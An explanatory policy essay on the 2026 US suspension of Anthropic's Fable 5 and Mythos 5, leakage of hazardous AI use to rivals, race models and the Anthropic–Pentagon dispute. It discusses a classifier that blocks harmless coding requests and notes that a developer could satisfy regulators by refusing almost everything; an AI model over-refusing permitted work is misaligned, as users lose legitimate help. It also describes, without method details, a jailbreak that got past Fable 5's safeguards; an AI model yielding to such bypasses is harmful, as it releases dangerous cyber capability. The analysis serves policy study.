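Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026, with stronger safeguards on the public Fable 5. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and met no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A person quoted in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment.

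On Thursday evening, Amazon told officials that its researchers had *jailbroken* Fable 5, meaning they had got past its safeguards. Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplied much of its cloud computing. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites one unnamed source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies called officials that night and the next morning.

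On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The company's side says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without describing the threat. The formal letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, although he cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

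The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not mention American customers, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The criminal penalties help explain the speed. Wilful violations of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, and few executives would risk that to test a legal theory.

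Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met Commerce officials on Monday. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of partners at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, returned before the public one because the government could approve its users individually.

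The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to screen requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in more than 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique that Amazon reported. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models, staff to work with its evaluators and computing power for its tests.

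### What customers did during the suspension

Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, and many customers could switch to Opus 4.8. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected businesses, advised them to find every internal tool that called the suspended models and disable or reroute it. It warned that some software that always used the newest version might have moved to Fable 5 automatically.

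Customers who worked in security were angrier. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred cyber and technology executives asked the government to lift the ban. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said the halt cut short the time defenders had to learn to use Mythos before attackers caught up. She also warned that a blunt restriction could push people into less transparent workarounds.

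Defenders had found the model useful. Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, reports in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the company's Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release after an early version of Mythos found them. However, he also reports that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source projects by late May, of which 97 had patches. With about 1,500 known flaws unpatched, many of these projects probably had plenty to repair during an 18-day interruption. The loss would have been greater for companies using Mythos to examine their own private code.

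No one appears to have published figures on how many customers switched to rivals or how much revenue Anthropic lost. Fortune (2026) predicted that foreign customers might move to models made in their own countries. The Next Web wrote of paying customers going elsewhere but gave no figures. In its October prospectus, Anthropic listed the June order among government actions that could hurt its business and warned that similar ones might follow. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) covers the warning but gives no figure for losses from the order.

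Anthropic's total revenue doesn't show whether the suspension reduced its sales. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which thezvi puts at 45% more than in the second. That implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, or about $127 million a day. This was more than double the first quarter's revenue, even though the suspension took up most of the second quarter's last 18 days. Losing 5% of sales throughout the suspension would have reduced revenue by about $115 million, or 1% of the quarter's total, which is much too small to notice in such rapid growth.

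Slower growth after the models returned is no better evidence. thezvi attributes it mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals', and also mentions customers' objections to the 30-day retention period for Fable data, which Anthropic introduced at launch to investigate jailbreaks.

The episode is also weak evidence of how customers would respond to a permanent stop. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses could have built much around it. Customers could expect it to return, since both sides had said they wanted a quick resolution.

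### What stopped working when Fable 5 returned

The new classifier blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging because Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. Anthropic had already made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and then extended the blocks further to cover Amazon's technique.

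Screening requests for dangerous uses can annoy many people because it also blocks harmless requests. As an invented example, suppose customers send Developer A ten million coding requests a day, and 1,000 of them seek help with an attack. A screen that catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest would stop 990 dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. A stricter screen that catches 99.5% of the dangerous requests but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop five more dangerous requests and about 50,000 more harmless ones.

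Anthropic has not published the real error rates, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the change was worth it. Some complaints about biology may have concerned old limits. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Fable 5 had blocked certain biology questions from the start, and users had tried the original version only briefly. Blocked requests still went to Opus 4.8, which meant many people lost some quality on a task rather than the ability to do it.

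A regulator that orders a repair should ask what share of attacks the new screen stops and what share of legitimate work it interrupts. If the regulator asks only about attacks, the developer can satisfy it by refusing almost everything.

### Did rival models have the same ability?

Anthropic mainly objected that the jailbreak had revealed nothing special. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company later tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws Fable 5 had found. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do this, including its small Haiku 4.5.

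Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a stake in the result. But it also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that normal defenders would ask. She thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report.

According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks argued that a way around the safeguards was serious almost by definition, because only they kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic itself had wanted the government to regulate as a cyberweapon. He denied that the order was related to the Pentagon's earlier designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain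 risk.

Officials reportedly also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. The report relied on unnamed sources and did not explain the evidence. Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter in their talks. The suspicion remains unconfirmed, though it wasn't absurd, since outsiders had gained unauthorised access to an earlier Mythos model in April.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic had good evidence that other models could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's tests. It did not claim that they could match the underlying model, Mythos 5, which it says finds and exploits flaws better than any other. The government was worried about how much of that greater ability a jailbreak could release. The small flaws found with one technique could not show this, because the answer depended on whether the same technique, or a modest extension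 of it, worked on tasks that only Mythos 5 could do.

Anthropic says that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a whole class of harmful abilities, and that the reported technique did not expose any harmful abilities unique to Mythos. It also says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the same testing unit, according to S&P Global (2026). The government has not published that analysis. Without it, Anthropic's account of this jailbreak is better supported, though the government had reason to worry about future jailbreaks.

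Krikorian makes a broader claim about rivals. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated multi-step cyberattack in two of ten attempts, and an early Mythos model completed it in three of ten. This doesn't establish that the two were equal, because models of very different skill could easily score this closely over only ten attempts each. Mythos 5 was also a later version than the one tested.

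### Writing a better order

The government probably needs some power to stop a dangerous model quickly. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that two days before the order, Amodei himself called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party and for the government to be able to block models that failed. The June letter suggests what such a power should include.

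An order should define the capability it forbids. Lutnick's letter named two products but did not specify what they must be unable to do. A better order would forbid Developer A from offering unvetted customers a model that can write working attacks on unpatched software, as measured by a fixed set of tests. The developer could then keep selling the model's other abilities, and it couldn't escape the order by renaming the product. American federal judges already have to describe in reasonable detail what an injunction forbids.

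The developer also needs to see the evidence so that it can respond. Anthropic says that the government gave it only a verbal account of the jailbreak. Officials may sometimes have intelligence that they can't share with a company, but they could show it to an independent assessor with a security clearance. Urgency is a better reason than secrecy for acting before the developer can respond. In urgent cases, American judges can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause. The June order lasted only slightly longer, but it had no expiry date and nobody had to justify it to a judge.

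**The order should state what will end it.** Sacks said Anthropic only had to fix the jailbreak. By the time the models returned, the company had also promised joint research and a share of its computing power, neither of which fixed anything in Fable 5. Those promises may be good for public safety, and Anthropic presents them as its own proposals. But Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and Bove notes that open hostility from the administration could have hindered the listing. A company in that position will agree to a great deal. Developer A's order should set a passing score on the named tests and require the regulator to arrange a retest within, say, ten days of a request.

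Equivalent models should face the same test. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government first. This could be a reasonable rule, but the government didn't publish the bar, so no other developer could tell whether its model met it. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in late June to a small group of partners at the government's request, as DW also reported. That looks like an attempt at similar treatment, though OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order three days after launch.

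Unequal treatment can also make companies less willing to report problems. A cyber law expert told Bloomberg Government that developers might stop cooperating voluntarily if inaccurate tests could lead to such drastic action. Kessler answered that companies now knew the government had tools to use against those that did not cooperate. Fear may well persuade developers to share a model before its release, but it is less likely to persuade them to volunteer the worst results of their own testing. A company could also report a weakness in a competitor's model in the hope of getting it shut down. That would be riskier for the company if the regulator then ran the same test on every comparable model, including its own.

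Regulators can treat developers equally only within their own jurisdiction. An American order can require Anthropic and OpenAI to obtain licences, but it can't recall copies of a Chinese model. Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese developer Moonshot, reproduced the exploit in Amazon's report, and Moonshot released a coding version under a permissive licence in the week of the ban. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that export controls can't stop the most advanced AI from spreading, and favour better regulation at home. A regulator drafting an order against Developer A should therefore also test the models it can't regulate, to find out what the developer's customers could use instead.

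## Estimating how much will move to rivals

A regulator can test rivals' models to learn what Developer A's customers could use instead. It also has to estimate how much of their use will move to those models and how much harm that use will do there.

Suppose hazardous use of AI models totals 100 units a year, 40 on Developer A's models and 60 on its rivals'. Developer A drops the capability, and hazardous use of the rivals' models rises to 88 units. The leakage rate is the rivals' increase divided by Developer A's reduction, which is 28/40, or 70%. Total hazardous use falls from 100 units to 88.

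Total harm can still rise if the rivals are less careful. Suppose each unit does 1 point of harm at Developer A and 1.5 points at its rivals. Harm is then 40 + (60 × 1.5) = 130 points before the stop and 88 × 1.5 = 132 points after it.

To see when this happens, let h be the harm per unit at Developer A. The stop removes R units there, which did h × R of harm. It adds L × R units at the rivals, each doing k times as much harm, where k is the relative hazard. The change in total harm is

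(k × h × L × R) − (h × R) = h × R × (k × L − 1)

Harm therefore falls only if k × L is less than one. In the example it is 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05, so harm rises by 2 points, or 5% of the 40 points that Developer A used to cause. When k is 1.5, the stop reduces harm only if leakage is below two-thirds. The table gives the change in harm, in points, for other values.

| Leakage rate | Rivals 0.75 times as hazardous | Equally hazardous | 1.5 times | Twice |
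|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −32.5 | −30 | −25 | −20 |
| 50% | −25 | −20 | −10 | 0 |
| 70% | −19 | −12 | +2 | +16 |
| 90% | −13 | −4 | +14 | +32 |

If the rivals are about as careful as Developer A, a rough estimate of leakage is enough, because stopping reduces harm at any leakage rate below 100%. If they are much less careful, stopping may be worthwhile at 50% leakage but not at 70%.

The 28 extra units count as leakage only if the stop caused them. If the rivals would have grown from 60 units to 70 anyway, the stop caused only 18, leakage is 45%, and harm falls by 13 points. A regulator who only compares rivals' sales before and after the stop will therefore overstate leakage in a growing market. If Developer A's own hazardous use would also have grown, to 50 units, the stop removed 50, and leakage is 18/50, or 36%.

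The relative hazard should be estimated for the use that moves to rivals, which may be more hazardous than their average use. Someone planning an attack has more reason to look for a substitute than someone who is just curious, and will probably choose the supplier with the weakest screening. Separate leakage estimates for vetted security firms and anonymous accounts would help.

### What sets the leakage rate

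In the example, 12 of Developer A's 40 units disappear. Perhaps no rival's model can do the work in 5 of them, the customers behind another 3 find switching too much trouble, and the customers behind the other 4 won't pay what the rivals charge. A regulator could estimate these numbers by asking a sample of customers what they would do and then testing whether the rivals could serve them.

Customers who have built software around one model switch slowly, and vetting by the rival slows them further. A bank's security team might wait weeks for approval, and a criminal who is refused would have to turn to a less careful developer or an open-weight model. Vetting at the leading rivals can therefore lower the leakage rate while raising the relative hazard of what does leak.

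Spare capacity and demand work together through the price. When Developer A stops, buyers compete for what the rivals can supply, and the price tends to rise. Let s be the percentage by which the rivals expand supply when the price rises by 1%, and d the percentage by which buyers cut back. The rivals start at 60 units and total demand at 100, so between them these two responses have to close the gap that Developer A leaves. Leakage is the rivals' share of it:

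L = 60s / (60s + 100d)

If s is 4 and d is 1, leakage is 240/340, or about 71%. If the rivals' data centres are nearly full and s is only 0.5, leakage falls to 23%. If they can serve any number of new customers at today's price, it approaches 100%. The formula is less accurate for changes as large as losing 40% of supply, but it shows why the same stop could cause much more leakage in a glut than in a shortage.

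The shortage of computing power in 2026 may not keep leakage low, because a hazardous capability may take up only a tiny part of a large rival's capacity, and the rival can make room for it by turning away less profitable work. Rivals may also be able to rent the machines that Developer A gives up. Even if Developer A keeps its machines and uses them to sell harmless services, it may win customers for those services from its rivals, leaving the rivals more capacity for hazardous work.

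Demand is likely to shrink most among legitimate users. A hospital with a fixed budget may scan less of its software if the price rises, while an extortionist who expects to make a million dollars will hardly notice. Worse quality is a more promising deterrent than a higher price, since an attacker can't use a model that fails at the task.

### How soon rivals gain the ability

If only Developer A has the capability, nothing can leak to rivals until one of them acquires it. Suppose they need six months, and leakage is 70% from then on. If Developer A would have sold the same amount every month, leakage averages 35% over the first year and about 58% over the first three years. If rivals need only three months, the first-year average is more than 50%. An estimate of leakage should therefore state the period it covers.

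Open-weight models deserve separate attention because a regulator can't recall them. *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks and estimated an average lag of about three months.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a more recent estimate that the US leads China in AI by four to eight months. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a rough check on Epoch AI's figure. But it is the forecasters' judgement, and it compares the two countries' best models, whether or not they are open-weight.

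For a particular capability, the lag could be much shorter or longer than any of these averages. In Anthropic's tests after the June order, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5, so there was no lag on that narrow task. Nobody has shown that an open-weight model could match Mythos 5 on the hardest tasks. General benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open models if their makers train with those benchmarks in mind. A regulator should run its own test of the capability on every major release and record when each developer passes. After a few releases, it would have an estimate of the lag for the capability it wants to stop.

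### What climate economists have found

A government that taxes carbon faces the same problem, because some production may move to countries that don't. Most estimates of this leakage rate come from computer models of world trade. The models simulate the same years with and without the tax, to separate the growth in foreign production that the tax causes from growth that would have happened anyway.

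Branger and Quirion (2014) combined 25 such studies in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* Without measures to prevent leakage, the estimates averaged 14% and typically ranged from 5% to 25%. When the simulated governments also charged importers for the carbon in their goods, the average fell to 6%. A few models give far higher figures. Babiker (2005), in *Climate Change Policy, Market Structure, and Carbon Leakage*, found leakage of up to 130% in a model where heavy industry had economies of scale and buyers treated goods from different countries as interchangeable.

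Studies of actual outcomes have tended to find little leakage. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence that Europe's emissions trading system had moved emissions abroad in its early years. However, manufacturers received many of their permits free then, so the policy gave them only a weak reason to move.

At 14% leakage, Developer A would reduce harm by stopping unless its rivals were more than seven times as hazardous. But that figure shouldn't be applied to AI, because national estimates are low partly because much of a country's carbon comes from heating, driving and power generation, which can't easily move abroad. Almost all use of AI models can move, so a steelworks that competes with imports is a closer comparison than a whole economy. AI use may also move faster than steel production, since a rival steelmaker may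 need years to build a new furnace, while a rival AI developer can serve a new customer on machines it already has.

Climate policies also usually bind every firm in a country or group of countries. A stop by Developer A alone is more like closing one steelworks while its neighbours stay open. A carbon tax raises the cost of production without forbidding it, so many firms stay and pay the tax. Each of these differences points to higher leakage for AI. Babiker's assumptions of large economies of scale and interchangeable products seem to fit the AI market better than those behind the average estimate.

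The harm from an AI capability also depends on who provides it, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, so climate economists can leave out k. They can also expect leakage to stop if the foreign factory closes, but a capability that leaks into an open-weight model stays available even after its developer shuts down.

### Racing with fewer competitors

Leakage rates describe where customers go. When one developer stops, the remaining developers may also change how fast and how carefully they work, which economists study with race models. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early and influential race model for AI.

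In this model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of care. If the AI is unsafe, every team gets nothing. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much teams mind another team winning.

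When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's care depends on its lead. Suppose the leader's level of care is s and it is ahead by D in capability. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own care to just under s − D, and its expected payoff would equal that level of care. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e), where e is enmity. The leader can therefore raise its care to D/e before the second team would gain by overtaking. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's care is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

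Under this formula, the leader's withdrawal can raise or lower the winner's level of care, depending on the gaps between the teams. With three teams at capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, and enmity of 0.5, the leader is 0.1 ahead and its level of care is 0.2. If it withdraws, the second team leads the third by 0.4, and the winner's level of care rises to 0.8. But if the capabilities are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.55, the leader's withdrawal lowers the winner's level of care from 0.8 to 0.1, because the remaining teams are closely matched. A regulator should therefore look at the gap between the developers that will remain, as well as the gap between them and the one that stops.

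Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams, more enmity and, to their surprise, more information about rivals' capabilities can each increase the danger. They modeled a race with a finish line, but Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. In that kind of race, companies have a continuing reason to hurry when the gaps between them are small, but any single loss is less final.

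### A race between three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, puts numbers on this kind of competition. Three labs start when AI can fully automate software engineering and finish when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and keeps that share until the end. Its payoff is

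(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount for arriving late) × (B + P × p)

B is the value of the lab's business if it survives, P is a prize for commercial leadership, and p is the lab's chance of winning that prize.

**In the prize contest, a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win.** A one-month head start raises a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%, and a one-year head start multiplies them by 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three are level. If every lab slowed equally, their chances would stay the same.

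A catastrophe at any one of the three labs destroys the payoffs of all three. Using a powerful model and training a stronger one are both dangerous. Safety research reduces both dangers over time, so a lab that reaches a capability later usually has better protection. A lab that speeds up puts its rivals' businesses at risk as well as its own, but considers only the risk to its own.

These forces determine how much extra safety a lab demands in return for another month of delay. The model adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole race into a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. Labs under a common rule would accept another month's delay if it lowered H by 0.0025, which is enough to offset the loss from waiting. A racing lab requires a reduction of about 0.083. Of this, 0.0075 offsets the loss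 from waiting, three times as much as under a common rule because the lab counts only a third of the benefit. The other 0.075 makes up for its lower chance of winning the prize.

The model's main inputs are illustrative. It takes the three labs, an 18-month race at full speed and a 75% probability of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. It assumes that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, 5% on safety and the rest on serving customers. Nobody has measured how strongly arriving early affects the prize. The model uses whatever strength makes 50% the best choice for a racing lab, so the 50% can't count as a finding.

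Given these inputs, a common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would cut research to 0.06% of computing power. The race would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be about 6%. If only one lab cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. A milder cut by one lab, to 10%, lowers the probability to 68%. That is a similar share, 30%, of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three labs.

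The rivals' slowing accounts for only the last four percentage points of the drop in probability. If they had kept research at 50%, the restrained lab's near-stop would still have lowered the probability to about 61%, because it almost eliminates one of three equal sources of hazard. Under the model's formula for arrival dates, cutting research from 50% to 35% delays the rivals by only about two months, because growing computing power and steadily improving AI researchers soon make up most of the difference.

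This corresponds to a negative leakage rate. The restrained lab reduces the cumulative hazard by about 0.44, and the rivals reduce it by about another 0.1, so L is about minus 20%. This is far from the 70% in Developer A's example, mainly because the race model doesn't include customers' payments. Labs in the model gain nothing from serving the restrained lab's former customers, so the most common kind of leakage can't occur.

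### When rivals slow down and when they speed up

When one lab holds back, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize. The rival then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution. But it can also have a reason to hurry, because the contest can become closer. If one of three evenly matched labs drops back, the other two are nearly in a head-to-head race, where a small head start adds more to a lab's chance of winning.

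The size of the prize determines which effect is stronger. If one of N equal labs slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if P/B is greater than N × (N − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, and with four it is 8. The calibration sets the prize at exactly three times B, which is the threshold for three labs, so rivals don't react to a very small cut by one lab. They do slow down if that lab almost stops, because each rival then has almost a one-in-two chance of the prize. A small head start then adds about an eighth more to a rival's chance than it did before, but the rival would lose about a quarter more in a catastrophe, because B + P × p has risen from 2B to almost 2.5B.

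A regulator might expect rivals to hurry, then, if there are several of them and each has a valuable business even without winning the lead. This is plausible for large technology companies that earn most of their money elsewhere. But nobody knows the ratio of P to B, so a regulator can't use the model to determine which side of the threshold today's developers are on.

The result also depends on the starting probability of catastrophe. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5–10%, though for broader questions than this one. If the model starts from 25% instead of 75%, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The model cannot be calibrated for races shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest makes 50% research the labs' best choice.

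The larger difficulty in applying the model to Developer A is that the model concerns overall speed. A developer that drops its attack tools can still spend half its computing power on better AI models and reach the finish on nearly the same date, so the model predicts no reaction from its rivals. The model applies much better to automated AI research, because giving that up would slow a developer down. For cyberattack or biological capabilities, the estimate has to come mostly from customers, capacity and lags.

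The same caution applies to the model's most unexpected result. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But publishing findings about a hazardous capability would itself give rivals that capability, which is what the regulator wants to prevent.

### People and language models in a laboratory race

Formal models assume that developers calculate their best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a development race. They recruited participants online, paired them, and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and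 a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff.

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead won 100 points, but a setback could wipe out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time under the 60% maximum therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

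The results supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions. Players were no more careful with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 players, the most reliable predictor was the opponent's previous choice. When the two players were level and a player had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

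The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the relationship was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

If developers resemble these players, a visible stop might make a rival a little more careful, and one developer's recklessness might spread, but the evidence for both is weak. The players' choices were not independent of what had happened earlier in the game, so the analysis can't show that one player's move caused the next. Players also bore all the risk they took, whereas much of the harm from an attack tool falls on strangers. Unlike a developer, a player couldn't drop one product and keep competing on the others.

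Simulating such races with language models is cheaper, but the models are poor stand-ins for rival companies. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. A regulator's choice of model could therefore determine whether the forecast shows cautious or reckless rivals.

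Small changes in the instructions could also reverse the pattern. In races of three to five players, GPT-5-nano normally took more risks when it was last than when it was leading. When the researchers told it that the company's executive had a strong appetite for risk, it took more risks when it was leading.

Pham and colleagues also checked whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not report this check for the seven models they compared with people, so it isn't clear how well those models followed the race.

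### How long before a rival overtakes

The last quantity to estimate is time. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives a formula for how long a follower needs to catch a leader that halts completely:

T = (1/c) × ln(1 + c × G/a)

G is the gap between the leader and the follower, a is the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and c is the fraction of the gap it closes each month by copying. Suppose the gap is 6 points and the follower initially gains 1 point a month. If all of that comes from its own research, it catches up in 6 months. If 0.2 points come from research and 0.8 from copying, c is 0.8/6, or about 0.13, and catching up takes 12 months because copying slows as the gap shrinks.

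The paper's starting case of 12 months is also an input. The AI Futures Project judged that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. From that estimate, the paper calculated that copying accounts for about 80% of the follower's initial progress. If the true share is lower, the estimate of a year is too long.

A leader can slow down without halting and still keep its lead, as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research would advance the follower. In the paper's calibration, devoting about 0.9% of computing power to capability research is enough. At 0.5%, with a quarter of its computing power on safety, the leader can lose its lead after about 20 months. The common rule in the race model allows only 0.06%, so one country's labs could keep to it alone for about a year before a foreign follower overtook them.

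*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) limits the delay at every stage of development to 12 months, since a longer delay at any stage could let a rival take the lead, even temporarily. In this scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months, so the whole process may take up to 30. Bringing the final model's risk under the proposed ceiling takes at least 17 months of safety research, even if the lab spends all its computing power on that research. If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

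For a single developer, a year is probably an overestimate. *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates that a follower six months behind the leader, with equal computing power, would catch up in 4.4 months. Developer A's domestic rivals may well be in that position. The formula also assumes followers have only one leader to copy. If another developer of similar ability carries on, followers can copy that one, and Developer A's stop will hardly delay them.

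Theft could shorten the time further. The AI Futures Project argues that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so if they race ahead, China could get a new capability soon after an American company develops it. A developer that stops its research before the capability improves further leaves less to steal.

Being overtaken in a capability it has already dropped harms Developer A much less than being overtaken across its whole business. For the regulator, the date when rivals will overtake it is mainly useful for estimating how long the capability will stay scarce. If it will stay scarce for only four months, a rule for rivals that takes a year to negotiate will come too late.

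## What happened when one developer stopped

Estimates of leakage depend on guesses about how customers and rivals will behave. A regulator can check those guesses against cases in which a technology company gave up a hazardous use and stayed in business. For each case, it should ask what the company stopped doing, who took over, how fast and on what terms. It should also ask what would have happened if the company had continued, although nobody can observe this counterfactual.

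The best-documented case is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because Anthropic sued and the government had to hand over its records.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI won agreements of the same size that summer, so the Pentagon had other suppliers before the dispute began.

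In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, an objection that better models might remove. Its objections to surveillance were more lasting. It argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and it called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

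Anthropic was therefore defending a narrow use ban, the shallowest kind of stop. The Pentagon's version of the usage policy already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce the ban, because once it had supplied a model, it could not see the Pentagon's requests, alter the model or shut it down.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might instead declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced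 that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

A *supply-chain risk* designation lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because someone might sabotage or manipulate its products. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the designation was much narrower than Hegseth had announced, covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On the morning of the day the letter arrived, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

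### Who replaced Claude, and on what terms

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, but moving the work took much longer. The Treasury removed Claude from its systems within about a week, but the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the move was still under way. Replacing Claude in classified systems was therefore set to take about seven months, although the Pentagon was in a hurry and had willing suppliers. Part of the delay probably came from the security testing a model must pass before the Pentagon approves it for operations.

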